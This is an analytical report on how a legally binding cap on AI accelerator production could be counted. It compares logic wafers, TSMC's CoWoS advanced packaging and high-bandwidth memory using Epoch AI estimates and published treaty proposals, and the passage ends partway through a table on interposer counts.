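# Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as counting units for a cap on AI chip production

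## How AI accelerators are made, and the idea of capping their output

An AI accelerator is a chip package built mainly to train or run AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. Large AI models need thousands of accelerators working together, so the number factories make each year limits how much AI training and use is possible. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed that governments cap the production of accelerators, or of the computing power they provide.

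A cap needs a counting unit, the quantity in which the law states the limit and inspectors measure compliance. Finished accelerators are one option, but they differ greatly in power between models. The alternative is to count something earlier in production. The usual candidate is logic wafers, the silicon discs on which processors are made. Two narrower candidates are the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself. Both look like natural places to measure production because they ran short when demand for accelerators surged in 2023 and 2024.

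### From wafer to server

Production begins with a logic wafer 300 mm across, on which a chip factory, or fab, builds dozens of identical processors called dies. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the dies for nearly all current accelerators, using its 5 nm or 3 nm process family. These are trade names for generations of technology, and the 5 nm family includes the process marketed as "4 nm", which TSMC uses for Nvidia's B200 and B300. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how many components the big accelerator designers use, assumes that a finished wafer costs roughly $17,500 to $20,000. Testing the wafer and cutting it into dies then takes one to four weeks. Typically 50 to 85 percent of the dies work, and the share is lower for larger dies because they are more likely to contain a flaw.

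High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes in stacks of DRAM dies, the same basic kind of memory that ordinary computers use. The dies are joined vertically so that the stack can sit right beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large volumes. One accelerator carries several stacks. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of HBM in total, and the later B300 has 288 GB. HBM is also the most expensive component. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent $22.0 billion on accelerator components in 2024, including $12.1 billion on HBM, $4.0 billion on packaging and $3.1 billion on logic wafers.

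Packaging joins the processor dies to the HBM stacks. TSMC's process is called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), after the order of its steps. TSMC first places the dies and stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. Many interposers fit on one 300 mm wafer, so the industry measures packaging capacity in CoWoS wafers. TSMC then cuts the wafer apart and mounts each piece on a substrate, a small board that spreads the fine connections out enough to connect to an ordinary circuit board. In the older variant, CoWoS-S, 95 to 99 percent of packages work. The yield of CoWoS-L, which TSMC introduced for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, started lower and has since improved. A failed package is costly because the good dies and memory inside it go to scrap too.

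After a final test, contract manufacturers mount the packages on boards and build the boards into servers. Nvidia lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among its contractors, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

The losses along the way determine how many accelerators a wafer is worth. Epoch AI uses this relation:

logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that survive)

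A hypothetical wafer holds 60 dies, of which 70 percent, or 42, work. If each accelerator needs two dies, that is enough for 21 packages, and if 95 percent of those survive packaging, the wafer yields about 20 accelerators. With a die yield of 50 percent, it would yield about 14. A regulator who counts wafers therefore has to know the accelerator's design and both yields to convert the count into accelerators. Designers and TSMC do not publish most of these figures, so outside analysts estimate them.

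The steps also happen at different times. Epoch AI assumes the following intervals, which it takes from trade and industry sources:

| Component | Time before the accelerator ships | Plausible range | When Epoch AI counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafer | 10 weeks | 8–14 weeks | When the fab finishes the wafer |
| HBM | 8 weeks | 8–16 weeks | When packaging begins |
| CoWoS | 8 weeks | 6–10 weeks | When packaging begins |

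A wafer spends months in the fab before any of this. On these assumptions, about two-thirds of the packaging for accelerators shipped in a given quarter took place in the previous quarter.

The law has to specify when a unit is counted as well as what the unit is, because a difference of a few weeks matters when output is growing fast. According to analysts' figures that Epoch AI collects, TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 35,000 to 40,000 a year later. At a steady rate, that is growth of about 16 percent every eight weeks. In a year like that, counting packages as they enter the line would give a total about 16 percent higher than counting them as they ship.

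Counting sales would be worse, because finished accelerators can sit in a warehouse. Reuters reported that Nvidia held around 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, a figure that Epoch AI uses in its estimates. Epoch AI also estimates that US export restrictions in April 2025 left Nvidia with another 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, which it had made for China. All of these chips had used wafers, memory and packaging, but none had yet appeared in sales.

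### The shortage of 2023 and 2024

When demand for accelerators jumped after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, TSMC's logic fabs were already making huge numbers of chips for phones and computers. Accelerators took only a small share of that output (around 7 percent of advanced wafers even in 2024, Epoch AI estimates), so TSMC could make more of them by raising that share slightly. It could not do the same with packaging, because CoWoS was a specialised process with few other customers. To increase packaging output, TSMC had to add packaging lines.

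TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity quickly, but demand still took nearly all of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98 percent of the capacity in the last quarter of 2024, and it quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying repeatedly that CoWoS was "sold out through 2025 and into 2026". The 98 percent figure is uncertain because TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity. Epoch AI drew a straight line between analysts' year-end capacity figures and divided its own estimate of demand by the result. Its demand estimate for Nvidia is fairly close to an outside one. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's use in 2024 at 187,000 CoWoS wafers, and JP Morgan puts it at 192,000.

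The case for HBM as a bottleneck in those years is weaker. The same four designers took 64 to 68 percent of the world's HBM throughout 2024, which Epoch AI calls "meaningful but not yet fully binding". The remaining third was not all spare, since it includes purchases by companies that Epoch AI does not track, among them Chinese firms stockpiling before US export controls. HBM was tight, then, but packaging was probably what actually set the number of accelerators in 2024. (In 2025 the two changed places.)

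This history should count less in choosing a unit than one might think. While packaging is the bottleneck, almost every CoWoS wafer that TSMC can process is used for accelerators, so an outsider can estimate accelerator output from packaging capacity. Once packaging lines stand idle, capacity is no longer a reliable guide to output, and inspectors have to count what the lines produce. The unit does not have to be scarce before a cap is imposed, because a binding legal cap creates its own bottleneck.

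The shortage of CoWoS packaging gave chip designers a strong commercial reason to find a substitute, yet *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) still finds "no current alternative at comparable scale or yield". This is some evidence that designers could not easily get around a cap on packaging, but a shortage that everyone expects to end gives them less reason to build a rival process than a permanent legal limit would.

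### Who has proposed a production cap

The idea predates most of the detailed treaty drafts. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) discussed a "compute quota", a legal limit on the amount of AI computing power that the industry may produce each year. They called it crude and listed its drawbacks. It would raise prices, hurting the users least able to afford computing power. It would probably cut chipmakers' profits, leading powerful firms to oppose it for as long as it lasted. It would give governments no control over who gets the chips. It would also discourage investment in new fabs, which take years and many billions of dollars to build, so output might not recover for years after a government lifted the quota.

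As an alternative, they described a "compute reserve" in which governments would buy most or all leading chips at market price, then release or lease them at whatever pace seems safe. Chipmakers would still have a reason to build fabs, but governments would need a great deal of money up front, and the chips would lose value in storage.

The objection about investment applies less to a cap on packaging than to one on logic wafers. Fabs could keep expanding for their other customers. TSMC more than doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024, which suggests that packaging capacity could recover faster than wafer capacity once a cap ended.

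*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes how a production quota could work. Authorities would first define a "high-performance AI chip" by criteria such as compute density, memory bandwidth or benchmark results. Countries or blocs, such as the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would then allocate quotas to their own manufacturers under an international agreement. Manufacturers would need a licence to produce above set thresholds. A firm that exceeded its quota or falsified its data could be fined, lose its licence or lose access to lithography tools and design software.

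The scheme is modeled on OPEC's coordination of oil output and the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly production quotas for controlled drugs, which are based on expected legitimate need. Applying a quota to AI chips is difficult because, unlike a gram of a given drug, an AI chip is not the same thing every year. The quota would also apply to chips, while manufacturers would log each batch of wafers on a tamper-proof ledger, so regulators would have to convert between the two using the yields and die counts described above.

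*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also proposes limiting chip production, in a draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would mainly cap the computation used to train a model, and it covers chip production mostly because unmonitored chips could be used to exceed that cap. Under Article VI, a technical body would monitor new AI chips from fabrication through sale to installation, covering HBM, logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. Where such monitoring is not feasible, production would stop until it becomes feasible.

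The treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips" but is not required to. The limit would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, while preventing any country from stockpiling enough chips to race ahead after quitting the treaty. Scher and colleagues also consider banning all new AI chips if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. A ban would still require some inspection to confirm that working fabs were making only other products.

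Three members of the same institute had earlier sketched a ban as a plan in its own right. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) called it a "Chip Production Moratorium" and rated how ready the necessary tools were. They gave their top rating to verifiably shutting down a fab, meaning that it faces no technological hurdle. They gave a middle rating to inspecting a working fab, for instance to confirm that it makes no more than a maximum number of chips, meaning that it would take significant effort in practice. By these ratings, a cap would be harder to verify than a closure.

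Production caps remain a minority idea even among people who want strong controls. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six would track chip production, but only two, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues, would cap it. The comparison is incomplete because it leaves out work that introduces only a single policy. Plan A, a July 2026 essay by the AI Futures Project, also includes tracking. It calls for a deal between the major powers to delay superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Auditors in chip factories would make sure that new chips go to monitored sites, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

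Nobody appears to have proposed a cap whose legal unit is packaging output or HBM output, such as CoWoS wafers or HBM stacks, so one would have to be drafted from scratch. Scher and colleagues would monitor HBM and packaging plants, and they list a large HBM capacity among the features that could help an inspector recognise an AI chip. Their proposed treaty measures computing capacity against the speed of an Nvidia H100, because they consider operations per second more important than memory. Al Ramiah and colleagues include the equipment for making HBM and for CoWoS-style packaging in a register of items to track.

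### Five tests for a counting unit

Logic wafers, packaging and HBM can be compared on five points: what share of output goes to AI, how many sites there are, how easy the units are to count, how stable their link to computing power is, and how hard it is to bypass the counted step.

A false label does less damage when AI takes a larger share of a production stage's output. Suppose AI takes 10 of every 100 units. If a factory passes off five more AI units as something else, it raises AI output by half, and inspectors have to find five false entries among 90. If AI takes 90 of every 100 units, the same five raise AI output by less than 6 percent and make up half of the units the factory declares as non-AI. A high share also means that the cap restricts production of fewer phones and cars.

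A small inspectorate can watch every production site if there are only a few. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that tracking new AI chips is feasible today because few facilities make them, and that it would become much harder if the supply chain spread out. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about 90 percent and the largest HBM maker's share at about 57 percent. Market shares like these give only a rough idea of how many sites inspectors would have to visit, because one firm may run many plants.

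A unit is easier to count if it is a discrete, standard object that the factory already records for its own purposes, as a 300 mm wafer is. Outsiders without access to those records have to estimate. Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm wafer output in 2025, based on revenue and assumed prices, were 4 to 13 percent higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, depending on the quarter. In a treaty, an error of that size could hide a violation or suggest one that never happened, so a cap would have to rest on producers' own declarations and some way of checking them.

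The cap is meant to limit computing power, but the law would count wafers, packages or memory, and each new generation of accelerators changes how much computing power one of those units provides. Even a perfect count can therefore become a poor measure of computing power. For example, enough HBM for 100 H100s would supply fewer than 28 B300s, and whether those B300s do more or less work than the 100 H100s depends on how much faster each one is. The computing power provided by a good counting unit changes slowly, or at least predictably enough for regulators to adjust the cap on a schedule.

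Finally, producers will look for ways to make accelerators without the counted step. This would cause leakage, meaning the production of AI computing power that does not count against the cap. Sastry and colleagues expect leakage from controls on computing hardware generally, because restricting one part of the supply chain puts pressure on the others, and buyers who cannot get the best chips have reason to use larger numbers of weaker ones. Producers could avoid a cap on packaging by joining dies to memory in a different way, and a cap on HBM by designing accelerators that use another kind of memory. Logic wafers are the hardest of the three to avoid because every accelerator needs a processor, but a producer could still use an older process that the cap does not cover.

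These tests can conflict. A law that counted only TSMC's CoWoS wafers would involve few buildings, but it would not cover anyone who joined processors to memory by another process. A law covering all advanced packaging would close that gap, but it would also bring in outside packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor, along with many products unrelated to AI.

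## Choosing which production stage to cap

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS advanced packaging capacity for AI chips, along with about 90 percent of HBM by value, but only about 10 percent of 3 nm and 5 nm logic wafers. These shares are the best argument for counting packages or memory instead of wafers. But they date from a year when most accelerators were still made on 5 nm lines, and the big designers have since been moving to 3 nm.

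### AI's share of each stage in 2025

Epoch AI first estimates, mainly from company revenue, how many accelerators each designer sold per quarter. It adds the designers' unsold chips, converts the total into wafers, packaging and memory, and divides each by world supply in the quarter when production probably used it. To estimate the supply of logic wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process family by an assumed price per wafer, then scales up on the assumption that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world total. It takes CoWoS supply from analysts' capacity figures. For HBM, it divides a memory maker's HBM revenue by that maker's market share, and checks the year's total against Micron's figure of $35 billion. Epoch AI ran the calculation 10,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs within plausible ranges.

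The yearly shares agree fairly well with outside estimates. For example, the research firm TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68 percent, and Epoch AI puts it at 69 percent. One of the wider gaps is over Google's TPUs, which Epoch AI estimates used 81,000 CoWoS wafers. JP Morgan attributes 96,000 to Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, but that total may include other AI chips. Using JP Morgan's figure would raise the four designers' share of CoWoS by only about two percentage points.

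AI's full share is probably somewhat higher than the four designers' share, because Epoch AI does not track other designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei. The HBM figure, however, may be too high, because it measures dollars and the four designers buy mostly the newer, more expensive generations. Their share of stacks or gigabytes is probably a little lower.

An earlier page by Epoch AI gave higher shares for the same year: over 90 percent of CoWoS, over 90 percent of HBM and about 12 percent of logic wafers. Most of the difference comes from the supply figures. For the earlier estimate, Epoch compared the accelerators shipped in 2025 with supply during the months when factories were making their parts. Epoch assumed fabs make the dies 16 weeks before shipment, so for logic wafers those months ran from September 2024 to August 2025. TSMC produced less in that period than in late 2025,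 and the total came to 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.

The newer estimate shortens the interval to 10 weeks and covers the use of wafers produced in calendar 2025, about 3.83 million. Twelve percent of the earlier, smaller total and 10 percent of this one are both close to 400,000 wafers, so Epoch AI's estimate of how many wafers AI used barely changed. The supply figures also grew, from 580,000–625,000 wafers to about 644,000 for CoWoS and from $31.6 billion to about $35 billion for HBM. Epoch AI now assumes that 70 percent of Nvidia's unfinished chips had already used memory and packaging, up from half.

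### How much a false label is worth

The figures for 2025 show how much more a false label is worth at a stage where AI's share is low. Suppose that 1 percent of the units not declared as AI really go into accelerators. The results are:

| Stage | World supply | Used by the four designers | Everything else | Extra AI output from 1% false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3–5 nm | 3.83 million | 383,000 | 3.45 million | 9% |
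| CoWoS wafers | 644,000 | 560,000 | 84,000 | 0.15% |
| HBM | $35 billion | $31.5 billion | $3.5 billion | 0.11% |

(The table treats everything the four designers did not use as non-AI output, although some of it was idle capacity or went to smaller AI designers.)

The same rate of cheating therefore yields about 60 times as much on logic wafers as on CoWoS wafers. To gain 9 percent through packaging, producers would have to mislabel about 50,000 of the remaining 84,000 wafers, which inspectors could hardly miss. The general rule is:

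extra AI output = share of other units with false labels × (1 − AI's share) ÷ AI's share

Extra logic wafers are useless without packaging and memory, which limits the damage somewhat. Nine percent more accelerators would have needed about 50,000 more CoWoS wafers and $2.8 billion more HBM. In 2025, supply exceeded the four designers' use by slightly more than that, but smaller AI designers had already taken part of the difference. Shortages at these later stages partly protect a cap on logic wafers for as long as they last.

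### Repeating the sum for 3 nm wafers

The 10 percent figure for logic wafers is already out of date for TSMC's 3 nm lines. heise online's report on TSMC's results for the third quarter of 2025, *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, still gave Apple and MediaTek as its examples of 3 nm customers. In 2026 the main accelerator families are converging on 3 nm. Nvidia is moving to it with Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, and Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 also use it. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report from March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) forecast that AI would take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

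If AI chips use 60 percent of wafers, falsely labeling 1 percent of the other wafers would add about 0.7 percent to AI output, but at 86 percent it would add only about 0.16 percent, nearly the same as for CoWoS in 2025. If the forecast is right, the simplest argument against counting logic wafers will no longer apply to 3 nm in 2027.

The forecast does not make logic wafers as a whole a good unit to cap, though. A cap on 3 nm wafers alone would miss Blackwell, which TSMC makes on its 5 nm family of processes and which Chiam and colleagues expect to outsell Rubin in 2026. The 5 nm family also serves many other customers, and TSMC offers versions of both 5 nm and 3 nm for cars.

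The 5 nm family is still large. In the third quarter of 2025, it brought in 37 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue and 3 nm brought in 23 percent (TSMC, 2025). A year later the figures were 28 and 33 percent, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October results call. At the wafer prices that Epoch AI assumed for 2025, TSMC would have sold about 97 wafers from the 5 nm family for every 100 from the 3 nm family. If AI takes 86 percent of 3 nm wafers and half of 5 nm wafers (the half is only a guess), its share of the two together would be about 68 percent, and a false-label rate of 1 percent would add nearly 0.5 percent to AI output. That is far less than 9 percent, but still three times the figure for CoWoS.

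Chiam and colleagues' 86 percent also includes the server processors that run alongside accelerators, such as Nvidia's Vera, and the networking chips that connect them. TSMC makes these on 3 nm as well. A cap on accelerators alone would leave wafers for these other chips uncapped, and the same designer often orders both kinds of chip from the same fab. Rubin wafers falsely labeled as Vera would be harder to spot than Rubin wafers falsely labeled as iPhone processors. A cap on all AI-related wafers would close that gap but raise another problem, because server processors also do ordinary computing work. TSMC's public accounts would not help an inspector much. They show that "high-performance computing" made up 68 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but that category is broader than AI and TSMC does not break it down by process.

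AI's share of a process family also changes as the family ages. Phone makers have usually been among the first buyers of a new process, and Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share of 3 nm to grow partly because phone chips will move to 2 nm. AMD's MI400 accelerator already uses 2 nm for its compute dies. A wafer cap would have to extend to 2 nm, where accelerators will again share production lines with phone chips. TSMC expects to more than double its yearly 2 nm capacity in 2027.

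A cap would itself lower AI's share of logic wafers. The forecast of 86 percent assumes that AI companies can buy as many as they want. If a government limited them to fewer, TSMC would offer the freed wafers to makers of phones and computers. For example, if a fab makes 100 wafers, 86 of them for AI, and a cap cuts the 86 to 60, other customers would take the remaining 26 and AI's share would fall to 60 percent. Falsely labeling wafers as non-AI could then add more to AI production. If all 40 non-AI wafers were secretly used for AI, production would rise by about 67 percent, roughly four times the 16 percent increase possible with the original 14.

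HBM has less of this problem. A memory maker with unwanted HBM capacity would switch it back to ordinary DRAM, which would not appear in the HBM count. Packaging probably falls in between, since CoWoS has few large customers outside AI but is gaining some. 许 reports on a Chinese financial news site, in *报道：台积电拟上调先进封装价格10%-20%，英伟达、AMD成本承压*, that demand for CoWoS has spread to server processors.

### How the tightest input moved

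CoWoS stopped being the clear bottleneck in the spring of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 99 percent of capacity in the first quarter and 83 percent in the second, and the share stayed below 87 percent for the rest of the year. TSMC increased its monthly capacity by about 70 percent between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025.

The supply of HBM tightened over the same months. The four designers' share of HBM reached 92 percent in the third quarter and 97 percent in the fourth. Nvidia's new models carried far more memory than its old ones, so its spending on HBM nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the world market only doubled. US export controls also reduced Chinese purchases, leaving more for American designers. The 97 percent figure is less certain than the yearly one, because Epoch AI assigns most of Nvidia's year-end stock of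 parts and unfinished chips to that quarter. But SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for the year, which is consistent with a tight supply.

By March 2026 Chiam and colleagues considered 3 nm wafers one of the biggest constraints, perhaps the biggest, followed by memory, and described packaging as "tight but easing". TSMC had much less room than in 2024 to take wafers from its other customers, because AI now needed more than half of the 3 nm output. It also could not expand quickly, because it was short of cleanroom space and had to build more before installing new machines. Chiam and colleagues expected the lines to run above 100 percent of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and the shortage to last about two years.

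Later reports mostly support their claims about wafers. Sohail (2026) reports in *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* that TSMC's 3 nm output had reached as many as 175,000 wafers a month by June and still fell short of AI demand. TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process that has reached its target, but it is making an exception for 3 nm. In October it confirmed two new 3 nm fabs in Tainan, one in Arizona and one in Japan, which should start volume production in 2027 and 2028. It is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. Shilov (2026) reports in *'Remember his face'* that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told customers in December that there were no extra wafers and blamed a shortage of chipmaking tools.

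The evidence on packaging is less consistent. In June, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reported that investors expected the shortfall to halve by the end of the year as TSMC and outside packaging companies added lines. Yet CoWoS was still in short supply in September, as were 3 nm and 2 nm wafers, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026). In October, TSMC was reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20 percent, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* called packaging one of the tightest links in the AI supply chain. A shortage of wafers limited Broadcom's output in early December, and EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) names packaging, optical components and circuit boards as further limits.

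Wafers are probably the tightest input at the end of 2026, though the margin seems small. A rise in packaging prices does not show that packaging is the tightest stage, since TSMC can charge more for anything scarce. TSMC also plans its packaging capacity around the number of 3 nm wafers it expects, and Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC would gain nothing by building packaging lines for dies that do not exist. Packaging is therefore likely to stay slightly less scarce than wafers. HBM is also still short, and Chen (2026), in *AI hands foundries pricing power*, expected the HBM and CoWoS shortages to be prolonged.

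### Whether the cap has to sit on the tightest input

The input in shortest supply has changed twice in about two years, and a treaty could take longer than that to negotiate. But a cap below current output works at any stage that every accelerator passes through. For example, if factories can make enough wafers for 100 accelerators a year, enough HBM for 110 and enough packaging for 120, they make 100 accelerators without a cap. If producers obey a cap of 80, they make 80 whether regulators count wafers, HBM or packages.

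The most that producers could gain by cheating is also the same. They could secretly make 20 more accelerators before running out of wafers, however much spare packaging capacity they had. This limit will rise when TSMC's new 3 nm fabs open in 2027 and 2028, even if nobody adds a packaging line.

Inspectors have to look for different things at each stage. In the example, packaging plants need only two-thirds of their capacity to reach the cap, so a third stands idle. Inspectors would have to detect whether a plant was running the idle lines and leaving those packages out of its declaration. A logic fab would have little idle equipment, because TSMC would fill the spare capacity with phone chips. Inspectors there would have to tell AI chip wafers from phone chip wafers.

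Idle packaging lines seem the easier of these problems to solve, because a government can close them, and Barnett and colleagues rated a closure as easier to verify than a working fab's output. Inspectors would still need to visit a packaging plant regularly if some lines were sealed and others running, but they could limit its capacity as well as its declared output. Limiting a 3 nm fab's capacity would also reduce the supply of chips to phone makers. However, closing packaging lines would make output slower to recover after the cap ended.

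A cap above current output would have no effect until new fabs opened. If the law allowed 120 accelerators in the example, the wafer supply would still limit production to 100. Governments might accept that if they mainly wanted to limit growth. They could then test the count for a year or two, when mistakes in it would do little harm.

Slack also lets companies stockpile parts before the capped stage. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about what that stock contained, about $1.4 billion of it was HBM for accelerators, equal to about 6 percent of the HBM Nvidia used in 2025. A packaging cap would not count this memory until it entered a package. Designers could buy more dies and HBM than the cap let them use, then package them quickly if the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues want to prevent this kind of race. Counting HBM as it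 leaves the memory maker would reveal a stockpile of memory, but not of dies. A packaging cap therefore needs at least a requirement that companies report their stocks of both.

### The effect on other buyers

A government could avoid the question of labels by capping a stage's total output, whoever buys it. This works badly where AI customers buy a small share of the output but pay well. Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC gives AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics, partly because their large, complex chips earn more per sale. If a law reduced total wafer output, TSMC would probably cut phone chips first.

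Suppose a law cuts a stage's total output by 30 percent, and AI loses supply only after other buyers have lost all of theirs. AI used 10 percent of advanced logic wafers in 2025, so cutting those would not reduce accelerator output. AI's share is 87 percent for CoWoS and 90 percent for HBM, so accelerator output would fall by about 20 percent with a CoWoS cut and about 22 percent with an HBM cut. A total cap on 3 nm wafers would reduce accelerator output by about 19 percent if AI's share reaches the 86 percent forecast for 2027, but it would first remove every other chip from those lines. A total cap is therefore a realistic option for packaging and HBM, while a cap on logic wafers would have to separate AI wafers from the rest and rely on labels.

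If wafers were labelled honestly, a cap on AI wafers would help other buyers, who are already losing out. Taiwanese chip designers have begun to receive notice of price rises for early 2027, which TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) puts at up to 20 percent. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the phone industry's 437,000 3 nm wafers to AI in 2026 would let TSMC make about 700,000 more Rubins. By the same ratio, a cap that prevented 700,000 Rubins would free about 109,000 wafers for phones and other products. A cap on packaging or HBM would free roughly the same number, since designers would have no use for dies they could not turn into accelerators.

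The direct losers from a total cap on CoWoS would be companies that use it for server processors and networking chips. AI data centres also need many of those chips, so it is hard to separate AI buyers from non-AI buyers here. A law that capped all "advanced packaging" could also affect Apple's products, which a cap on CoWoS alone might leave untouched. 许 reports that TSMC's planned price rise for advanced packaging, which is not limited to CoWoS, could make iPhones and MacBooks more expensive.

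Capping HBM would probably harm other buyers the least. It would also ease the shortage of ordinary DRAM, because HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit. Based on 2026 figures from Chiam and colleagues, HBM makes up about 9 percent of the bits in total DRAM demand. If memory makers cut HBM output by a fifth and moved the wafers to ordinary DRAM, they could supply extra memory equal to about 5 percent of total DRAM demand. That would be modest relief, since Chiam and colleagues consider a similar shift of about 3 percent, from weaker sales of consumer devices, too small to change the market much.

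Memory makers might also resist an HBM cap less than expected. HBM used to earn them much higher margins than ordinary DRAM, but the shortage has raised DRAM prices so much that the margins are now close, and ordinary DRAM may even earn more. While that lasts, a company that obeys the cap can make ordinary DRAM instead and lose little profit, so it has less to gain from making HBM in secret. But Chiam and colleagues expect buyers to offer more for HBM in the 2027 contracts, which would restore some of the incentive to cheat.

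## Counting advanced packaging output

A cap on packaging could count the wafers TSMC's lines can process each month, the wafers they actually process, the area of the interposers on those wafers, or the finished packages. Interposer area is probably the best unit for a law because packages are growing quickly. A wafer that fits about 29 packages of an older model may fit only seven of a new one.

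### What inspectors would have to see

| Unit | What an inspector has to see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Installed wafers per month | The machines in each plant and the speed of the slowest step | Does not show how much the plant makes |
| Wafers processed | Every wafer that enters the line | Packages per wafer vary with package size |
| Interposer area | Every wafer, plus the size and number of interposers on it | Misses dies stacked on other dies |
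| Finished packages | Every package that passes its final test | A small package counts as much as a huge one |

Installed capacity is the easiest to check. An inspector can list the machines in a plant and work out how many wafers a month the slowest step can handle, without seeing any customer's product. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that new machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, so a few visits a year might be enough. But a plant that goes from 60 to 100 percent use makes two-thirds more without adding machines. Some of the capacity also serves products other than AI chips. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, expected Apple's A20 phone processor to add to demand for the equipment that places chips on wafers.

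To count wafers processed, inspectors need continuous access to the line or its records. The natural time to count a wafer is when a machine places the first die on it, because a bare interposer provides no computing power and a later count would miss the dies and memory scrapped in failed packages. This choice also fits the usual public figures, which measure CoWoS capacity in wafers started. But not all of those wafers are for accelerators. Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expects demand for processors that support AI agents to increase AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027.

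For interposer area, inspectors need the same wafer count, plus the dimensions of each design's interposer and the number that fit on a wafer. They can measure both without learning anything about the circuits. The main weakness of this measure is that it counts only the bottom layer of stacked dies. AMD's MI300, for example, has nine processor dies on top of four others (Vardaman 2025, *Trends and Infrastructure for AI*). Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* puts the growth of capacity for SoIC, TSMC's stacking process, at 90 percent a year through 2027, so interposer area will probably miss a growing share of dies.

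Finished packages are closest to what most people mean by an accelerator, and manufacturers already test them. But a cap on their number would reward designers for making each package bigger, and TSMC's System-on-Wafer process can already turn a whole wafer into one package. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon*, reports that TSMC's wafer-level technology can join 58 very large dies. A law that counted packages would treat the result as equal to an H100, which has one large die.

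A regulator could use more than one unit. The legal limit could be an area, which inspectors would calculate mostly from wafer counts. They could then compare the result with the number of finished packages, and use the list of machines to estimate the plant's maximum output.

### Package size and the wafer count

Converting between packages and wafers takes two numbers:

CoWoS wafers = packages ÷ (packages per wafer × yield)

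Making a million packages at a 97 percent yield takes about 35,500 wafers if each wafer holds 29 packages, and about 147,000 if each holds seven.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates the number of packages per wafer by adding up the area of the processor dies and HBM stacks (counting each stack as 11 by 11 mm), estimating the interposer's dimensions, and calculating how many interposers fit on a wafer. For example, the H100 has an 814 mm² die and six memory positions, which together cover about 1,540 mm². With gaps and edges, the interposer is probably 1,600 to 1,700 mm². (Vardaman gives about 1,600 mm² for the older A100, which has a similar layout.) The B200 has two dies of about 800 mm² each and eight stacks, which together cover about 2,570 mm² before gaps.

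A standard approximation for the number of rectangles that fit on a round wafer is:

N ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and A is the area of one interposer. The first term divides the wafer's area by the interposer's. The second subtracts the incomplete interposers around the edge. A wafer holds about 25 interposers of 1,700 mm², or about 5 of 4,700 mm².

The approximation works well for small dies but undercounts interposers this large by several per wafer. Drawing square interposers on a grid, with a 3 mm margin at the wafer's edge, gives higher counts. In the table below, a reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 mm². The industry measures interposer size in reticles.

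| Interposer | Area | Approximation | Squares on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the size of an H100's | 1,700 mm² | 25 | 29 |
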